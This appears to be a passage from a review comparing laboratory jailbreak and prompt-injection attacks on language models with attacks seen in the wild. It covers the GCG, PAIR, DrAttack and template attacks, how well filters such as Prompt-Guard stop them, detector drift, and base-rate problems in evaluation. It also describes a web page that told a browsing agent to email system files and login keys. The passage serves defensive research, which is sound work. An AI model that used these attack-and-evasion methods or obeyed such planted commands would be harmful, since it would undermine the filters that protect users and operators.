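Some laboratory attacks are about as fluent as what people post online, though the well-known GCG attack is much less so. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) gives average perplexities for several attacks on Vicuna 13B. GCG scored 1,025 and requests translated into Zulu scored 1,098. PAIR scored 60, and DrAttack, which swaps in harmless-looking synonyms, scored 15. A type labelled IJP, probably short for "in-the-wild jailbreak prompts", scored 41. That figure was identical across 500 prompts, so it may come from a single template.

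Experts who attack deployed products also use different techniques. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested use ciphers, and most came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme and from British and American government testers. In the contest with master's students, only about a tenth of conversations contained disguised text. Ciphers are probably most useful against filters that read the request, which bounty hunters have to get past. But Zhu and colleagues chose their jailbreaks to cover many techniques, so the share that use ciphers doesn't show how often experts use them.

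Researchers also tend to report the settings under which an attack worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other settings of the PAIR attack succeeded on requests where the best setting had failed. A developer who defends only against the published settings could therefore remain vulnerable to attackers who use different ones.

The definition of success can change which laboratory attack looks most dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each. Translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model judged whether they were specific and convincing. In one set of 50 answers, 31 had only translated the request back into English. Persuasion had the highest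 success rate under the stricter language model judge, at 52.7%. It is also closer to the false pretexts that real offenders use, so some of the apparent gap between laboratory and observed attacks may come from scoring methods that rank the wrong attacks highest.

### Where they agree

Laboratory and observed attacks both reuse existing text. A few dozen templates account for nearly all of the web prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Several automated jailbreaks also start from human-written templates and vary them.

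Plain commands also appear in both laboratory and observed attacks. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, one web page contained a command telling the AI to email the page's owner a system file, the contents of a folder for login keys and the machine's address. In experiments, Ye and colleagues used similar commands, which usually failed without more convincing framing.

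### Popular templates against filters

Templates from the internet often work on a model with no extra protection, but a filter can catch them easily. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. They then added eight defences, first one at a time and then all together. The attacks included the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks. These are the average success rates for six of the attacks:

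| Attack | How it works | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Popular template | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA | Template plus random search | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| DrAttack | Harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| PAIR | A model rewrites the request | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
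| TAP | A model explores several rewrites | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |

Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped the human templates and nearly everything derived from them, including LAA, the strongest attack on undefended models. Chu and colleagues explain that these prompts resemble each other and differ from ordinary messages. Attacks that use newly written text for each request had fewer patterns for the filter to recognise.

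They conclude that researchers should give lower priority to attacks that build on old templates, which is reasonable advice for people looking for new weaknesses. A company choosing its defences still has to deal with those templates, because ordinary users copy them and AIM works 62% of the time on a product that relies on a perplexity filter alone.

The 62% also overstates what the template adds, because plain questions succeeded 42% of the time on average. The other two popular templates succeeded only 43% of the time. On Llama 3, all three templates lowered the success rate, from 39% for plain questions to at most 2%. Without any jailbreak, the models answered 86% of the questions about political activities but only 3% of those about illegal activities. The high rate for political questions fits the cases of real misuse, in which propagandists seldom seemed to need a jailbreak.

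Chu and colleagues measured which attacks got past the defences, but did not measure how many harmless messages all eight defences together would block. Few companies could tolerate running all eight if each adds its own false alarms.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

A filter that recognises current jailbreak templates may miss later ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary messages dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

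Most benchmarks cannot show this decay because their examples have no dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot contains no drift, however researchers split it. If they split it at random, the detector may also train on attacks newer than those in its test set, so its score overstates how well it would detect future attacks.

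Piet and colleagues kept a jailbreak detector up to date by retraining it each week on its own labels for the new messages. Over the whole period, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels did no better. The method worked because public jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector labelled nearly all of the next week's messages correctly. It did much worse when it started with only one week of human labels.

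The self-trained detector often misses attacks that look completely new. It caught just 12% of prompts made with GCG and 9% of those made with AutoDAN, another automated attack. Suppose optimised strings make up 1% of all attacks, and a detector misses 90% of them but only 0.3% of everything else. Optimised strings would account for about three quarters of the attacks it misses. A rare kind of attack can therefore matter a great deal once a filter catches most of the common ones.

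To find new attacks, the team built a second detector that tests a prompt's effect on the model rather than its wording. When the model gives a harmful answer, the detector keeps the text around the request and replaces the request itself with ten other harmful ones. If the model answers at least five different kinds of harmful request, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak. The detector caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. It was worse than the first detector on ordinary jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using the two together.

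Only part of the data records real use. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 texts on JailbreakChat and adding harmful requests themselves. Half of the simulated users picked the texts with the most votes, and half picked those gaining votes fastest. The result shows how the popularity of public templates changed in 2023, and private jailbreaks may have changed faster.

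*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that works on live traffic. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update a small filter. When staff confirm a new kind of attack, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and adjust the examples to correct the filter's mistakes. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, while the old process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

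Sangfor's count of fifteen new threats in two months suggests faster change than Piet and colleagues found, but it includes new kinds of harmful topic, such as help with gambling, as well as new jailbreaks. Staff collect some of those jailbreaks from customers, their own testers, security forums and new research papers rather than from traffic, so the product also learns to stop laboratory attacks. The automatic search for new topics sends staff only groups of at least 30 unusual conversations, so it would miss someone who makes a quiet request 20 times.

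### Do benchmark scores predict results on real traffic?

The best recent evidence, though indirect, suggests that results on laboratory attacks often don't carry over to observed attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, as is usual, a classifier scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that, the figure fell to 91.2%. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 percentage points.

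One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier that guesses "harmless" for anything resembling the office emails in one of the harmless sets will usually be right. Another classifier could tell which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed the features that seemed most tied to particular datasets, the results barely changed, so this explanation is unproven.

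Results for Meta's filter, Prompt-Guard, also vary with the test. It stopped all three of the popular templates that Chu and colleagues tried. On Piet and colleagues' wider collection, it caught 87% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary messages. In Fomin's tests, its successor caught 49% of jailbreaks and 37% of indirect prompt injections, with 0.4% false alarms. The versions and settings differ, so the figures don't show that the filter got worse, but a buyer would learn little from any one of them alone.

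None of these tests used a product's real traffic, and even the product's owner may be unable to run a test that does. *CorrectGuard*, by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft (2026), explains that privacy rules and contracts can stop staff from reading customers' messages. The company then knows what its filter decided, but not whether the decision was right. Across 13 public datasets, three open filters were right only 58% to 69% of the time on average, mostly because they missed about half of what they should have flagged.

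Faulkner and colleagues tried to get around the problem by having a second model predict whether each of a filter's decisions was correct. For the weakest filter, the predictions were right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that the filter was always right. The second model's accuracy fell to 59% when privacy rules also kept the message from it and it received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint. These tests also used public datasets instead of real traffic.

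Harmless messages make up a far larger share of real traffic than of most test sets. If half of a million messages are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages raises 480,000 alarms, and 99% of them are correct. If only 100 of the million are attacks, it catches 95 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends choosing a false alarm rate that is acceptable for the product, setting the detector's threshold on realistic traffic, and reporting the detection rate for each family of attack separately. The company comparing A and B needs these separate rates too, so that it can weight them by whatever mix of attacks it expects.

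### What each kind of data leaves out

Records of real attacks include only those that somebody noticed, so they omit the undetected successful attacks that a developer would most like to study. Suppose crude templates and subtle pretexts are equally common, but a provider detects 50% of the templates and 5% of the pretexts. About 91% of the recorded attacks will then be templates.

Public collections have other gaps. Google left the prompt injections it had seen on social media for a separate study. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and kept only about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long role-play stories written to get explicit content. Much of the public data is also from 2023, when people were attacking much weaker models.

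The way researchers collect conversations can affect the data more than who is attacking does. Creo and colleagues found some of their largest differences between two DEF CON contests held a year apart for the same community of hackers. A random conversation from one contest had about a 73% chance of being longer than a random conversation from the other. Most differences between jailbreaking communities and the general public were much smaller.

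Laboratory data favour attacks that researchers can publish and automate. A method that runs on thousands of requests without human help makes a better paper than three weeks spent pretending to be a security tester, even if the pretence works better. Existing datasets also shape new ones. Piet and colleagues studied single messages partly because so many datasets consist of them, and their own dataset now adds to that number. Some subjects are missing for legal or ethical reasons. Chu and colleagues left out questions about child abuse, so their results don't show how well models resist such requests.

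Some of the differences in the table are probably real, because they don't depend on which attacks get recorded. Attackers of commercial products don't have the model's weights, providers ban accounts, and someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see the agent's answer. The differences in aim are less certain, because toxicity scores make crude language look like the main purpose of jailbreaking and searches for famous phrases find a lot of pranks.

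It is harder to judge how rare optimised strings are. In the example of systems A and B, they make up 1% of recorded attacks, and A is the better choice unless their true share is above 15%. For the records to be that wrong, an optimised attack would have to be only one eighteenth as likely to be recorded as any other attack. That is implausible for gibberish, but more plausible for automated attacks that read like a person's writing.
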